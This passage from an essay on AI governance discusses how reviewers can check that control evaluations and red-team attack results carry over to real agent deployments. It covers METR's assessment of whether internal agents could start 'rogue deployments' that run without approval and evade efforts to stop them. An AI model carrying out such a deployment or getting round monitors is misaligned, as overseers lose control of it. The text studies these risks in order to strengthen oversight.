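A review tied to one model is out of date when the next model arrives, and a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

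METR assessed whether these agents could have set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without the knowledge or approval of the people in charge. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would let them succeed. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

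Permissions, monitors and human reviewers belong to the company and often outlast a model, so an assessor who studies them at the company level can reuse that work in coverage arguments for later models. But a company-wide conclusion is too coarse to settle whether one agent may do access management for one team, which requires results for that class of task. Company-level and model-level reviews complement each other if the first checks the description of the deployment and the safeguards, and the second checks the attack results.

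METR disclosed the concessions it made to get four companies to take part. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could redact non-public facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These concessions don't make the published findings wrong, but if companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. A simple remedy is to announce each review when it starts, so that people notice if no result appears.

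Access has since improved, at least at one company. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance.

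Other reviews still follow the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August 2026 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that report. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows eight main claims in the argument on misalignment. None of them states that the tests match the work the models do, although the claims that safeguards would probably mitigate harm depend on that match.

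### What rules ask for

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) agree to something like coverage for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run evaluations with external validity, meaning the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators should give the model tools that match its expected use. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

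A company could satisfy this wording with a fairly poor coverage argument, because the code sets the goal without requiring a sampling record, results for each class of task, or a list of what went untested. The code also describes external validity in terms of the model's behaviour, whereas a control case depends on whether the safeguards perform as well in deployment as they did under attack in the test.

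California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. They must also explain how they use third parties. The law doesn't require evidence that tests match the deployment, so a developer with weak tests could probably comply by describing them accurately. Publication would still help, since outsiders could then criticise the tests.

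State rules may also be short-lived. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter by thezvi, covered a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Anthropic notes that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the value of that pledge depends on what the auditors can demand to see.

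### Seven documents to ask for

The list below draws on the arguments in earlier sections and the problems METR found. It isn't an existing standard. A reviewer should have all seven documents before accepting that test results apply to a deployment.

| Document | What it should contain | Sign of a weak submission |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description | Permissions, data, safeguards and longest unattended run for each task class | It describes intended uses, while the access records show wider permissions |
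| Sampling record | The source of each test task, who chose it, and every run, including runs before repairs | Only the last run appears |
| Grid of task classes and harms | Attempts and successes in each cell, with a reason for each empty one | The reasons for empty cells cite no access record |
| Results by class, with intervals | Attack success with the safeguards on and off, the effort spent, and an upper bound that allows for shared environments | One average for the whole deployment |
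| Untested classes | Each class withheld from the agent, and what enforces the limit | The list is blank, or a written instruction is the only barrier |
| Transfer checks | Dated predictions and the measurements that followed, including the misses | Every prediction came true, and none has a date |
| Expiry conditions | Numbers that end the approval, and the person who acts on them | The approval lasts until a "significant change" |

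Of these, the sampling record is the easiest to leave out and probably the hardest to reconstruct later. A company that ran four rounds of 300 random attacks, repairing the safeguards after each of the first three, can truthfully report that none of the 300 attacks in the last round succeeded. Readers also need to know about the 900 earlier attacks. Similarly, the final count of 0 in 16 in Anthropic's staff survey doesn't show that five people had first answered differently.

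A developer that lists no untested classes of work has probably not looked for them, because any large deployment includes work that nobody thought to test. The external review of DeepMind's safety case found a related problem. The case never defined its deployment, so nobody could tell what lay outside it.

Reviewers can check the domain description themselves by drawing tasks from the access records and asking which test tasks represent each one. If 5% of real tasks fall outside the tested classes, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 45%. Reviewers should therefore draw some tasks at random and others from sessions that used high-stakes permissions, where even one mismatch matters.

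The developer has its own reasons to want these documents. In METR's review of the pilot, the reviewers recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models in advance, so that surprises would be easier to notice. A company that buys an agent from a supplier should ask for the attack results and expiry conditions in the contract, but write the domain description itself, because the supplier doesn't know what permissions the company will grant the agent.

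A reviewer with time for only two of the seven should read the results by class and the list of untested classes.

### A first deployment and a new domain

Before a first deployment, there is no log of the agent's real work, so the domain description has to come from tasks staff have already done, and the transfer checks have to use a closed copy of the company's systems. A reviewer can reasonably approve such a case only provisionally, one class at a time, and ask for the live measurements within a few weeks.

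Reuse starts from a better position in some ways. Suppose the company in the running example has run its agent for six months, then buys a smaller firm and wants the agent to do the same ten classes of work there. It now has a real log, tested attack policies and a measured transfer error. All of them describe the old domain, so the reviewer should ask for three more things:

1. A comparison of the two domains for each class, covering permissions, data, safeguards and the people who review flagged actions.
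2. A prediction of the attack success rate in the new domain, written before anyone tests there.
3. New random tests in the new domain, with the number depending on the stakes.

The third requirement limits how much the company can cut testing. In a low-stakes class with a 3% ceiling, the reviewer might accept 60 clean tests instead of 100 if the comparison shows no important differences. Sixty clean tests bound the attack success rate at only 4.9%, so the reviewer would also be relying on a judgement that the old results carry over. In a high-stakes class with a 1% ceiling, that would be relying on the judgement too much. The reviewer should ask for the full 300 tests, because 60 would come out clean about 30% of the time if the true rate in the new domain were 2%.

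With five classes of each kind, the company needs 1,800 random tests instead of 2,000, only 10% fewer. Most of the benefit of reuse is that the red team already has its attack policies, its scoring rules and a good idea of where to search. It should still turn the safeguards off and check that the policies work on the new firm's software.

### Objections

Joshua Clymer lost some faith in control evaluations after helping to write a sketch of a control safety case. In his commentary for Redwood Research, he writes that he used to imagine a procedure that, given a red team and some safeguards, would produce a reliable bound on risk. He now thinks that people make assumptions at every step, and that it isn't practical to settle them all by experiment. For example, the test tasks may be useless because a real model would act over longer periods than anyone can simulate.

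He is right, and the seven documents don't remove the need for judgement. Someone still has to decide where one task class ends and another begins, or whether a planted file is as hard to copy as real data. The documents do show where each judgement was made, so a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the whole case. METR did this when it marked one claim about Opus 4.6 as uncertain and accepted the others. But Clymer also infers that control may not justify high confidence once models come close to beating the safeguards, and better documentation doesn't solve that problem.

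Clymer also thinks safety cases are increasingly unlikely to work as a form of regulation. He still considers them the best way he has found to make progress on evaluating safety, and suggests that each leading company and relevant government body have at least one person thinking through the details. On this view, the list is useful mainly to people deciding whether to deploy an agent, with or without a law requiring a safety case. That seems a sensible way to start, but companies that don't want to know whether their agents are safe would use the list only if a binding rule required it.

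Anthropic's pilot took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Delay is a problem in itself when a company releases new models faster than it can finish a report on the old ones.

In the running example, the time spent on red-team testing is easy to justify for code changes, which are common, but hard to justify for access management, which is rare. If a person needs half an hour to judge each of the 3,000 attempts, judging takes 1,500 hours, while staff would need 100,000 hours to do the code changes. For access management, the red team needed 540 tests in 108 environments to support a 1% ceiling with correlated results. At two working days per environment and half an hour per test, that is about 2,000 hours, while staff could do the work itself in 1,700. Unless the company can reuse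 the environments for its next agent, it should leave access management to people. The objection that testing takes too much time is therefore often a reason to narrow the deployment, and only sometimes a reason to ask for less evidence.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because task records contain customer data and trade secrets, and a list of untested classes would help an attacker. The usual answer is to show everything to a trusted evaluator and publish the conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the weakness of that answer. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder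 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development.

Coverage evidence should be easier to publish than that. A company can release the number of attempts, the number of successes and the upper bound for each class without revealing any task. It can name the untested classes to the evaluator and publish only their share of the work. METR's criteria for judging redactions are useful here, particularly whether the missing text matters to any disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

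Anthropic's staff are allowed to share most information with the embedded METR team, but not customer data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators can therefore compare test tasks with the company's internal work much more easily than with customers' work. For customers' deployments, either the customer has to make the comparison or the company has to prepare records with identifying details removed.

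The last objection is that companies will produce the documents and nobody will examine them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, since there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Those with the power to demand a review may also not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can require an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

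Standard documents would give auditors some of the definite claims that Cotra finds missing. For example, an auditor can check a statement that attacks succeeded in none of 300 randomly chosen access management tasks by rerunning 30 of them. The auditor should hold no shares in the developer, choose which 30 tasks to rerun, talk to staff who haven't seen the developer's answers, and publish its disagreements along with its verdict. If the developer chooses the sample, the staff and the wording, a complete set of documents is compatible with almost any level of risk.
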